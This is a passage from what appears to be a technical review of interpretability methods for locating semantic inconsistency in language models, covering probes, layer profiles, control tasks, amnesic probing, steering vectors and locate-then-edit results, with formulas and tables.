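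Sadanandan and Behzadan tested how well the activation of the feature they had found in MedGemma-4B predicts whether a paraphrase will flip the answer. The AUC peaked clearly at layer 17, where it was 0.76, compared with 0.58 at layer 10 and 0.59 at layer 25. However, they tracked only one feature, whereas a probe on a full hidden state can use any information in it. They presumably applied the layer 17 autoencoder at every layer they tested, because features with the same number in different layers' autoencoders have no shared meaning. That autoencoder would fit layer 17 best. Later layers may carry just as much information about flips in another form.

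*Hallucination-R1* (2026) traces individual cases in which a paraphrase makes a model give a wrong answer. At each layer, it compares the log-probability of the correct answer with that of the wrong one. In one case the correct answer was "Greek", but one paraphrase led to "film" and another to "English". The gap between the two log-probabilities was similar for the original and reworded questions in early and middle layers, but differed in later ones. A few cases can't show whether this pattern holds generally. The method also converts hidden states into answer probabilities, so it may miss differences that don't yet favour a particular answer.

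### When shared words outweigh shared meaning

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, measured distances between hidden states, which requires no answers from the model. Each of their test items has three texts:

- an anchor, such as "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building"
- a paraphrase, "The building contains the parked motorcycle"
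- a distractor that shares most of the anchor's words but not its meaning, "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building"

A layer succeeds on an item if the anchor a and the paraphrase p are closer to each other than either is to the distractor x:

d(a, p) < min{d(a, x), d(p, x)}

The distance d is the Euclidean distance between hidden states scaled to length 1, so it ranks pairs the same way as cosine similarity. If the order of the three distances were random, a layer would succeed on a third of the items. Rizwan and colleagues used all 4,752 items of SugarCrepe++, a set of image captions, and 5,000 items from CounterFact, a set of factual statements. Each CounterFact item provided 25 triplets, for a total of 125,000. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models before and after instruction tuning, and two models trained to produce sentence vectors.

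When they averaged hidden states over all tokens, the success rate often fell in the middle of the model and then recovered. They place this dip at 40 to 60% of the model's depth, or roughly layers 13 to 19 in a 32-layer model. With the last token's state, the success rate stayed flat or rose slowly over the same layers, and on CounterFact it was consistently lower than with averaged states. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and they still often failed on SugarCrepe++. The models trained to produce sentence vectors were nearly perfect on CounterFact, but they also struggled with captions in which only an attribute or a relation had changed.

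Individual words are least readable in the middle layers, so high readability cannot explain why those layers fail. Rizwan and colleagues trained probes to identify each input token from its hidden state. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle and then partly recovered. Performance on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also dipped in the middle. Shared words can evidently dominate the distance between two hidden states even at layers where a linear probe has trouble identifying those words.

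Instruction-tuned models had nearly the same success rates as their base models up to about mid-depth, but their rates rose faster in later layers. This suggests that instruction tuning mainly changed the geometry of the later layers, although it doesn't show that training only those layers would have had the same effect. In a separate result, 2,000 successive edits to facts in Llama 3 8B changed the most likely next token for 56.6% of unrelated prompts that shared wording with an edited fact, compared with 49.3% of unrelated prompts with different wording. Fine-tuning for consistency could have similar side effects, so a test of it should include questions that are worded like the training questions but ask for something else.

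*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that paraphrases have dissimilar hidden states in early layers and similar ones in the central layers, while randomly paired sentences have a similarity of zero throughout. This finding and the valley seem to conflict, but they can both be true because only Rizwan and colleagues compared paraphrases with distractors. Suppose that between an early and a middle layer, a paraphrase's cosine similarity to the anchor rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while a distractor's rises from 0.4 to 0.85. The middle layer then fails the test because the distractor is now closer to the anchor than the paraphrase is.

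Layer-by-layer results also depend on the similarity measure. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares the hidden states of different models for the same inputs. Similarity for paraphrases rose above similarity for scrambled sentences within the early layers. But the gap between natural sentences and inputs stripped of structure or meaning changed with depth in different ways under different measures, so a peak or valley under one measure may not appear under another.

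### Relations between words

Diera and Scherp tested whether probes can recognise that two words are synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, or that the first is more general or more specific than the second. They took 1,000 pairs for each of these five classes from WordNet, a database of English words. They put each pair into three short sentences, such as "The word A relates to B", and averaged the hidden states over all tokens. Both words were in the same input, so the model could compare them directly. No word appeared in both training and test pairs.

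In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were 74% accurate on synonyms at the best layer and 72% on average over all layers. For antonyms, the figures were 98% and 91%. The best layer was uncertain, and Diera and Scherp found no layer specific to any of the relations. They do conclude that the information is concentrated in the middle layers, partly because the centre of mass of each profile lies near the middle:

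centre of mass = Σ l · a_l / Σ a_l

Here a_l is the accuracy at layer l, and dividing by the highest layer number gives a value between 0 and 1. But a flat profile also has a centre of mass of 0.5. Even if accuracy rose steadily from 50% at the first layer to 100% at the last, the centre would only move to about 0.56. A centre near the middle is therefore weak evidence that accuracy peaks there.

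The flat profile also depended on familiar wording. When Diera and Scherp tested the Llama probes on a new sentence, "A occurs with B", average accuracy over the layers and relations fell from 72% to 47%, while peak accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. At many layers, the probes had apparently learned something specific to the training sentences. This is another reason to test consistency probes on wordings absent from their training data.

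Cosine similarity barely distinguished the relations. In the middle layers, synonym pairs and antonym pairs had almost the same similarity, although the probes could separate them. Two hidden states can be close overall and still differ along the direction that a probe uses.

### Reworded instructions

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured how much changing the instruction alters the hidden states for the same text or image. The squared difference between the states under two instructions was 0.01 to 1% of the states' squared size in early layers and 10 to 100% at the top. The instructions asked for different things, so this growth with depth doesn't measure inconsistency.

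A second experiment did use paraphrases. With Llama 3 8B and 1,920 short stories, Cheng and Kriegeskorte started from the question "What topic is this text about?" They then fitted a map f from the last-token states under this question, X_A, to the states under a rewording of "What emotion does this text express?" Finally, they tested how well the map predicted X_B, the states under the original emotion question, for stories not used in the fitting:

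R² = 1 − ‖X_B − f(X_A)‖² / ‖X_B − X_A‖²

A value of 1 means the map exactly reproduces the states under the original wording, and 0 means it does no better than leaving the topic states unchanged. Maps fitted to rewordings did about as well as maps fitted to the original wording in all but the earliest layers. For LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images, the maps fitted to rewordings came close to those fitted to the original wording mainly in deeper layers.

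The early layers may have lower R² partly because of how it is calculated. The states under the two questions barely differ in those layers, so the denominator is small and even a slight effect of wording lowers R² considerably. The experiment covers only three rewordings and one dataset for each model. It suggests that an instruction can have a similar effect across wordings from quite early layers onward, but a map can fit well overall and still miss the small differences that flip individual answers.

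### The part of a layer that researchers probe

Most layer profiles use the residual stream after each layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) compares it with seven other points inside each layer, including the outputs of the attention and normalisation steps. The study includes more than 54,000 probing evaluations on nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, covering 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages.

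The probe worked best at the normalisation step just before the MLP in eight of the nine models, and never worked best in the residual stream. For Qwen3 8B, average accuracy was 57.6% in the residual stream after the last layer, 58.3% in the residual stream at 60% depth, and 61.1% at the normalisation step at the same depth. In the smallest Llama model, moving the probe from the last layer to 60% depth lowered accuracy by 1.1 points in the residual stream, while moving it to the normalisation step at that depth raised accuracy by 2.0 points. Normalisation may help because it evens out the lengths of the token vectors before the researchers average them, which keeps a few very long vectors from dominating the average.

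The best depth was about 70% for the Qwen3 models and near 50% for the Llama and Gemma models. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Rizwan and colleagues, who found a valley at 40 to 60% depth and usually found the best scores in the last few layers. Both studies averaged over tokens, tested Llama and Gemma models and included text classification. But Rizwan and colleagues probed only the output of whole layers and used fewer classification tasks, all in English. These differences may explain the conflict, but neither study tested this.

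Odonnat and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can change how probe accuracy varies across layers. When they probed an image model on data very different from its pretraining data, accuracy was highest in intermediate layers. After they fine-tuned the model on that data, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer. The best layer to probe may therefore change with fine-tuning.

### Why the profiles need not agree

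The studies above differ in whether they measure equivalence of inputs, similarity of hidden states or agreement of answers. The last two do not always match. For example, suppose a hidden state has two coordinates and the model answers yes when the second is positive. The states (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.995 but lead to different answers. The states (10, 3) and (−10, 3) have a similarity of −0.83 but lead to the same answer. In both cases, the geometry does not show whether the questions meant the same thing.

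| Study | Model | What it measures | Where it measures | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Semantic Consistency* | Llama-2-7B-Chat | agreement of answers | each head and MLP, last token | near 50% early, high in layers 11–32 |
| *LF-Steering* | Llama-2-7B-Chat | agreement of answers | whole layer | about 65% early, higher in layers 17–32 |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | MedGemma-4B | answer flips | one feature | peak at layer 17 of 34 |
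| Rizwan and colleagues | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 | distance to paraphrase and distractor | whole layer, mean over tokens | valley at 40–60% depth, then recovery |
| Diera and Scherp | Llama 3.1 8B | relation between two words | whole layer, mean over tokens | broad, no reliable peak |
| Cheng and Kriegeskorte | Llama 3 8B | carry-over between reworded instructions | whole layer, last token | good in all but the earliest layers |
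| Odonnat and colleagues | nine models | text classification | eight points per layer, mean over tokens | best at 50–70% depth |

Probes that predict whether a model's answers agree should score high in late layers whatever causes the inconsistency, because the model computes its answer from the last token's final hidden state. Even a probe on concatenated states can detect an unusual answer there, and unusual answers are less likely to match. The high late-layer scores in *LF-Steering* are therefore weak evidence that inconsistency arises in those layers, since a difference between the prompts in earlier layers may have caused it. Probes that predict whether two prompts are equivalent may not score high in late layers, because a model can discard that information once it no longer helps to predict the next token.

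The best layer also depends on the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examines behaviours that models learn in fine-tuning and that certain system prompts bring back. It correlates the strength of each behaviour under these prompts with the similarity of the hidden states to those under the training prompt. For broadly harmful behaviour, the correlation was highest at layer 16 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 32 in Qwen2.5-14B. For writing in capital letters, it was highest at layers 27 and 47 respectively, close to the output. A consistency profile may likewise peak closer to the output when the inconsistency is only in format.

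Changing the label can have a similar effect. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) probes for two kinds of parallel between texts. The probe scores for parallels between stories were between 0.33 and 0.35 at every layer, while those for rhetorical parallels rose from about 0.73 in early layers to more than 0.90 in later ones. But the distance between the passages alone gave a score of 0.98 for rhetorical parallels, so even a steep rise need not mean that later layers capture more of the meaning.

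Across these studies, the earliest layers are usually the worst at predicting agreement and at placing paraphrases close together, and good scores tend to span many layers. Results conflict most for the middle layers, which can appear best or worst depending on the label, how tokens are pooled, the comparison texts and which part of the layer is measured. None of these studies measures input equivalence, distance between states and answer agreement all on the same pairs in the same model, which would show how much of the conflict comes from differences in measurement.

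## Tests of whether the model uses what a probe can read

A layer profile shows where a probe can predict whether two answers agree, but not whether the model's answers depend on the information the probe reads. Most tests of this dependence concern other properties, mainly grammar and more recently answer formats, facts and moral wording. The ways probes misled researchers about those properties should also apply to consistency probes, which are the same kind of classifier. But the amount of readable information that the model doesn't use may differ between properties.

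### Why readable information can go unused

The probe itself may have learned the task. If it can identify each word from its hidden state, it can memorise a label for every word, even if the model does not represent that label anywhere.

The label may also correlate with another feature. Suppose most paraphrases that flip answers contain a negation. A probe that detects negation will then predict flips, and altering the model's representation of negation will change its answers, because interpreting the question depends on negation. Even an intervention that changes the answers would therefore not show that the model represents whether two questions are equivalent.

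Finally, a probe may read information that no later step uses. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes an algorithm in which this happens. The model receives a series of rearrangements of some objects and has to give their final order. At layer 3, the model computes the order so far at position 3, and position 4 uses that result. The order then remains stored at position 3 in all later layers. A probe at layer 20 could read it perfectly, but changing it there would not affect the final answer. The models in the study used other algorithms, but any residual stream can hold unused copies like this.

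Activation patching can detect such cases. Li and colleagues copy hidden states from a clean run into a run on an altered input and calculate

effect = (D_patched − D_altered) / (D_clean − D_altered),

where D is the log-probability of the clean run's answer minus that of the altered run's answer. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. The 28% recovery in the pleural effusion case is the same calculation: (2.0 + 0.625) / (8.75 + 0.625) = 0.28. That test does concern semantic consistency, but it covers a single pair of questions.

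### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a control task to test how much a probe can learn by itself in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so "cat" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The model they probed was ELMo, a language model from 2018.

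| Probe | ELMo layer | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | first | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | first | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The linear probe and the small network are equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the network can also memorise most of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

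The comparison between the two layers is more worrying for anyone choosing a layer to fine-tune, because accuracy and selectivity favor different layers. Probes on the first layer score 0.6 points higher on accuracy, but probes on the second score 5.4 points higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer, which may explain its small lead in accuracy.

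*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like real language, because the best solution is to memorise the tags of known words and guess the most common tag for new ones. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that hidden states cannot contain the information needed for a random task.

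The controls in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* instead test whether probes rely on a state's position in the chain of reasoning. The probes predict which hidden states from the chain recover the right answer when patched. Early states do so more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B.

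A probe for semantic consistency could be relying on the wording of the instructions. To rule this out, a researcher could shuffle the real labels among pairs that use the same two instructions. A probe that does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must be separating consistent from inconsistent items that share the same wordings. The 500 pairs in *Enhancing Semantic Consistency* are probably too few for this test, because they average about two per combination of instructions.

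Even a perfectly selective probe may read information that the model does not use. Control tasks only test whether the probe has memorised its answers.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender transmits a first block of t_1 labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels, the total length in bits is

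L = t_1 · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states),

where p_i is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. A label that the probe expected with a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and a label it was sure of costs nothing.

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. One layer's probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, for a total code length of 10 + 4.6 + 4.4 = 19 bits. Another layer's probe gives 0.6 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, for a total of about 37 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the pattern in the labels is much easier to learn from the first layer.

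Voita and Titov measured description length on ELMo, using a larger network as the probe. At layer 0, which holds word vectors without any context, the description length was 173,000 bits for real parts of speech and 302,000 for random tags. This suggests that ELMo encodes the real tags better, as expected. Accuracy gave the opposite order, at 93.7% for the real tags and 96.3% for the random ones.

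Both methods correct for memorisation, but they can still lead a researcher to pick different layers. In the same experiment, layer 1 was better by the number of bits the real tags took (96,000, against 115,000 at layer 2), while layer 2 was better by the probe's selectivity (7.9 points, against 5.6 at layer 1).

### Removing the information

If a model uses a property, removing it from the hidden states should damage the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property and removed the direction it relied on:

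h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

For example, if h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 0), removing the component along w gives h′ = (0, 1). After this removal, w gives every state the same score. The researchers repeated the process until no linear classifier did better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT then predicted each word from its altered hidden state. Its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

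| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Types of names | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

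Probes could read phrase boundaries quite well, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only 0.085, although six points are too few to establish much. The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing phrase starts lowered its accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries in an earlier part of the network.

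The removal method was less precise than it seemed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for three of the properties, and for two of them random removal did more damage than targeted removal. For fine-grained parts of speech, the method removed 765 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states. Mean projection, which removes one direction per label based on the label's average hidden state, needed only 45. It lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after random removal. With LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about the label, accuracy fell to 71.0%, compared with 94.0% after random removal. The evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information to predict words is therefore much stronger than before.

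They did not repeat the test for phrase boundaries, but removing too much is unlikely to explain a result in which the removal caused no damage. A more serious worry is that these methods remove only what a linear classifier can read, so the model might still use information about the property that is encoded nonlinearly.

Removing a probe's direction can also make the model appear to use information that it ignores. Suppose a hidden state holds the same value twice, h = (a, a), and the output depends only on the first copy. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights will weight both copies equally, so removing its direction turns (a, a) into (0, 0). The output changes only because the first copy is gone.

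### Probe scores and grammar in 32 models

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models whose grammar is easier for probes to read also handle grammar better. They trained probes on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters to recover a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test sets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. In a pair such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", the model succeeds if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

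Probe scores explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The slope was zero for a probe that also had to predict the direction of each link. The relationship was significant in only one of 13 areas of grammar, the agreement between words like "herself" and the words they refer to. Even that may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on similarities between isolated words, with no grammar involved, significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms.

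Agarwal and colleagues also checked, sentence by sentence in four difficult test sets, whether the probe found the link that the answer should depend on, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe was right and the model wrong, or the reverse, in 40 to 60% of cases. This is roughly the rate expected if the model's correctness were unrelated to the probe's. If a model is right half the time regardless of what the probe finds, and the probe is right with probability p, the expected mismatch rate is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 50% for any p.

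These results undermine any inference from a high probe score to good behaviour. A model may not behave consistently even if a probe can easily read consistency from its hidden states. But the results do not show that models do not use the grammar a probe can read, since nobody changed the hidden states. The probes also received only the grammatical sentence of each pair, while a model's success depends on the probabilities of both. Finally, the study compares the best layer of one model with the best layer of another, whereas targeted fine-tuning requires comparing layers within a model.

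### Steering along the probe's direction

If a model's answer depends on what a probe reads, pushing the hidden state along the probe's own weights should change the answer. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tried this on six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints in the training of each. The tasks were controlled contrasts between answer formats, some of them with distracting cues. The intervention was

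h′ = h + λ · w/‖w‖,

where w is the probe's weight vector. Xun measured the change e in the model's answer margin, which here is the score of the right token minus the highest score of any other token. Random directions of the same length provided a mean effect μ and a standard deviation σ for comparison:

z = (e − μ)/σ

By training step 1,000, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.99 at every model size. The models' own answers improved far more slowly. In the largest model, the AUC of the answer margin rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint, step 143,000. Steering had little effect, with z between −2 and 2 in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Four of the other five effects were in the wrong direction, all within the first 2,000 steps. The only significant positive effect was in the largest model at step 8,000. With 48 tests, about two should fall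 outside −2 to 2 by chance.

The result is a strong reason not to treat a readable direction as a way to control the model, but it has limits. At many early checkpoints, there was little behaviour to steer, because the larger models' own answers were barely better than guesses. The pushes were also small. In the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model, hidden states typically extended 2.16 units along the probe's direction, so the one-unit push at λ = 1 was less than half that length. No push at this strength moved the answer margin by more than 0.016. However, Xun also tried a range of strengths and found flat responses where the effect was null. A repeat on two OLMo-2 models gave similar results, with weaker effects.

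Xun limits the conclusion to steering vectors added while the model runs, and writes that the null results do not count against methods that change the weights, such as fine-tuning. Steering can only work through existing connections, but training could create a new one from readable but unused information to the output, so a layer where steering fails may still be worth training.

### When every layer scores near the ceiling

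A profile in which every layer scores 95% gives no reason to prefer any of them. Reblitz-Richardson, whose probes for moral wording reached this point early in training, proposes a second measure called fragility. It depends on how much random noise a trained probe can tolerate. The critical noise σ* is the smallest σ at which accuracy on

h + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I),

falls below 60%. Suppose a probe has weights of length 1 and every hidden state lies at a distance m from its decision boundary, on the correct side. With noise, the probe is right with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This reaches 60% at σ ≈ 3.9m. Two layers with m = 1 and m = 4 are both 100% accurate without noise, but their critical noise is 3.9 and 15.8.

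Raw critical noise also depends on the size of the activations, so comparisons between layers need a version scaled by that size. If the second layer in this example were a copy of the first with every number multiplied by 4, it would look four times as robust without representing anything better. In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of activations grows about eightfold from early to late layers. At training step 36,000, late layers tolerated 7.1 times as much noise as early ones, but only about twice as much after Reblitz-Richardson divided the noise by the size of the activations at each layer. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, raw critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7, while probe accuracy stayed near 95%. The scaled version stayed roughly flat, so the fall was mostly an effect of scale.

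Critical noise differed between fine-tuned models even when their probes were about equally accurate. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of an early checkpoint of the model with LoRA, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on text by Darwin. Probes on all three had almost the same peak accuracy, 74 to 75%. Critical noise was 7.4 after the fables, 6.9 after Darwin and 5.6 after the moral statements. With a finer estimate that corrected for scale, the gap between fables and moral statements shrank to 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91. The difference is small and only just distinguishable from zero, but it suggests that fine-tuning for consistency on a few repeated templates might make a representation easier to disturb without lowering a probe's accuracy.

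A model may not use a representation, even a robust one. In an exploratory test on OLMo-3 7B, probes read moral wording best at layer 10, but interventions had the greatest effect at layer 0. Reblitz-Richardson treats this only as a lead, because the interventions had no control for specificity and the probe's best layer was unstable. The study also leaves open whether the probes would work on paraphrases of their test sentences, as a consistency probe would have to.

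### A readability measure that predicts steering

Not every measure of readability fails to predict the effect of an intervention. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, introduces the Linear Accessibility Profile, whose main component requires no training. It applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix W_U to the hidden state at layer l, as if that layer were the last. Researchers call this the logit lens. The measure is

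A(l) = share of prompts for which the largest entry of W_U · norm(h_l) belongs to the correct next token.

To steer, Billa took the average hidden state of prompts with a target answer, subtracted the average for other prompts, and added the difference to the hidden states of those other prompts. The study covers 24 two-way contrasts, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, and five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Across contrasts, the highest value of A and the largest increase in the target's probability had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model. Part of this correlation comes from contrasts where both A and the effect were close to zero. Among contrasts where A exceeded 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, and at least 0.84 in the other three models.

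A trained probe was much worse for choosing which layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, it was more than 93% accurate at every layer. In a task of continuing sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, while steering at the layer with the highest A raised it by 0.350. For arithmetic, the increases were closer, at 0.113 and 0.130 respectively.

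However, the much simpler rule of always steering at the second-to-last layer did nearly as well as A. It gave the same result on three tasks, because A peaked at that layer too, and an increase of 0.120 on arithmetic. A is therefore good evidence that a contrast can be steered and that it should be steered in late layers, but it is less useful for choosing among those layers.

The explanation for A's success is that it measures what the model's output step can read. If C stands for that step, adding a vector d changes the scores approximately as

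C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d).

Steering works when C(d) favours the target token. A high A means the hidden states already differ in ways that the output step turns into the right tokens. A trained probe can use any direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional hidden states, including directions that barely affect the output.

Xun steered along probe weights and Billa along differences between averages, which could reconcile their results. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates and the answer margin equals the first. The average state is (1, 0.2) for yes and (−1, −0.2) for no. The coordinates vary independently around their averages, with standard deviations of 2 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The second coordinate predicts the label more reliably, so the best linear probe has weights proportional to (0.5, 40) and is about 98% accurate. Moving the state a distance of 1 along these weights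 changes the answer margin by about 0.01, while moving it the same distance along the difference between the two averages, (2, 0.4), changes the margin by 0.98.

Both studies include Pythia-2.8B, so the choice of model cannot be the whole explanation. The studies also used different tasks and vector lengths. Many of Billa's vectors for Gemma-2-2B were around 100 units long, while Xun usually steered by one unit, although lengths in different models are not directly comparable. Settling the question would require steering the same model on the same task along both directions, by the same distance.

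For semantic consistency, A has the same drawback as probes that predict agreement. It was zero in roughly the first 70 to 80% of layers and highest near the output, so a high A in a late layer does not show that a mismatch began in that layer, or that training it would work better than training an earlier one.

### What a test of consistency would need

Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information, and Xun and Billa steered towards particular answers. These interventions act on one run at a time and target properties of a single input, but whether two answers agree is a property of the pair. A probe on concatenated states could still be tested this way, because its weights split into one vector for each prompt. A researcher could remove each vector from the corresponding run and see whether the flip rate falls further than it does after removing random directions.

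The test has to measure accuracy as well as the flip rate. Removing the direction that separates yes from no, or steering every prompt towards yes, could bring the flip rate to zero by making the model give every question the same answer. In amnesic probing, damage to the output is the sign that the model used the information, but here damage can look like an improvement. The same requirement applies to the closest existing tests, which edit attention heads selected by a consistency probe or train selected layers.

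## Changing activations at the places a probe selects

Both studies that probed Llama-2-7B-Chat for semantic consistency went on to edit the places where their probes scored highest, and the answers mostly became more accurate and more consistent. It is tempting to conclude that the probes had found the source of the inconsistency. The reasoning behind such locate-then-edit methods has four steps:

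1. A probe on a component's output predicts whether the model's answers agree.
2. The component therefore behaves like the whole model, so it probably causes the inconsistency.
3. Editing the component's output makes the answers more consistent.
4. The component was therefore responsible.

*Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing* presents step 2 as an assumption. A high probe score does not establish it, since a model may not use information that a probe can detect. The edit in step 3 is stronger evidence because it changes the model's activations and its answers. But an edit can make answers more consistent without correcting what made them inconsistent, so step 4 follows only if similar edits elsewhere would have worked less well.

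In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) note that a successful edit does not show whether edits work better where localisation is stronger, whether the edited component is necessary, or whether it is the best place to edit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same kind of distinction for refusals of harmful requests in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but this does not show that the researchers have found the mechanism of refusal.

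### The same push for every prompt

Yang and colleagues edited the attention heads and MLPs with the most accurate probes. For each one, they computed a vector b from its outputs h at the last token and added a multiple of b to every new output:

b = (mean of h over prompts from consistent pairs) − (mean of h over all prompts)

h′ = h + αb, with α = 5

Since about half the pairs were consistent, the overall mean lies roughly halfway between the consistent and inconsistent means. The vector b is therefore about half the difference between those two means, so with α = 5 the edit moves each output by about 2.5 times that difference.

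The edit adds the same vector whatever the prompt, so it doesn't change the difference between a component's outputs for two wordings. It can therefore produce agreement only through its effects on later layers, or by pushing both answers the same way. Suppose two wordings have answer margins of 0.5 and −0.5, so the model answers yes to one and no to the other. Adding 1 to both gives 1.5 and 0.5, and the model answers yes both times, which is an improvement only if yes is correct.

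The table compares this edit with the later method LF-Steering and with ordinary fine-tuning on 500 examples. The first number is accuracy in per cent. The second is the standard deviation of accuracy across instructions for the three classification datasets (lower is better), and the mean similarity between answers for the two question-answering datasets (higher is better).

| Dataset | Unedited | Edited heads and MLPs | LF-Steering | Fine-tuned |
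|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustMRPC (do two sentences match in meaning?) | 67.15 ± 5.36 | 68.62 ± 4.47 | 68.38 ± 4.41 | 80.14 ± 2.40 |
| RobustSST2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 85.66 ± 4.88 | 89.90 ± 4.54 | 90.13 ± 3.14 | 91.39 ± 1.94 |
| RobustBOOLQ (yes-or-no questions) | 46.40 ± 10.55 | 57.50 ± 5.10 | 66.40 ± 3.39 | 81.80 ± 3.87 |
| PopQA, sport | 50.83 / 0.79 | 53.20 / 0.80 | 64.43 / 0.78 | 74.03 / 0.95 |
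| PopQA, capitals | 73.33 / 0.73 | 74.36 / 0.77 | 75.19 / 0.83 | 70.89 / 0.91 |

The head and MLP edit improved both measures on every dataset, but some of the gains are tiny. RobustMRPC has 408 test cases, so a gain of 1.47 points is six cases. If the edit fixed 16 cases and broke 10, for example, the net gain of six would be only slightly more than one standard error. The smaller standard deviation on RobustMRPC is also weak evidence of an improvement. If the cases are evenly divided among the six test instructions, each instruction has 68, and sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The fall in standard deviation from 10.55 to 5.10 on RobustBOOLQ is much harder to attribute to chance.

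Yang and colleagues' classification test sets may also favour any changed model over the original. When the six instructions led to different answers on an item, they picked one instruction for each distinct answer. If the unedited model is right under five of the six, the test set keeps one right case and one wrong case, so the model scores 50% on that item. An edited model that is also right under five, but fails under a randomly chosen instruction, will average 83% on the same two cases without being any better. Comparing an edited model with another edited model is therefore more informative than comparing it with the unedited one.

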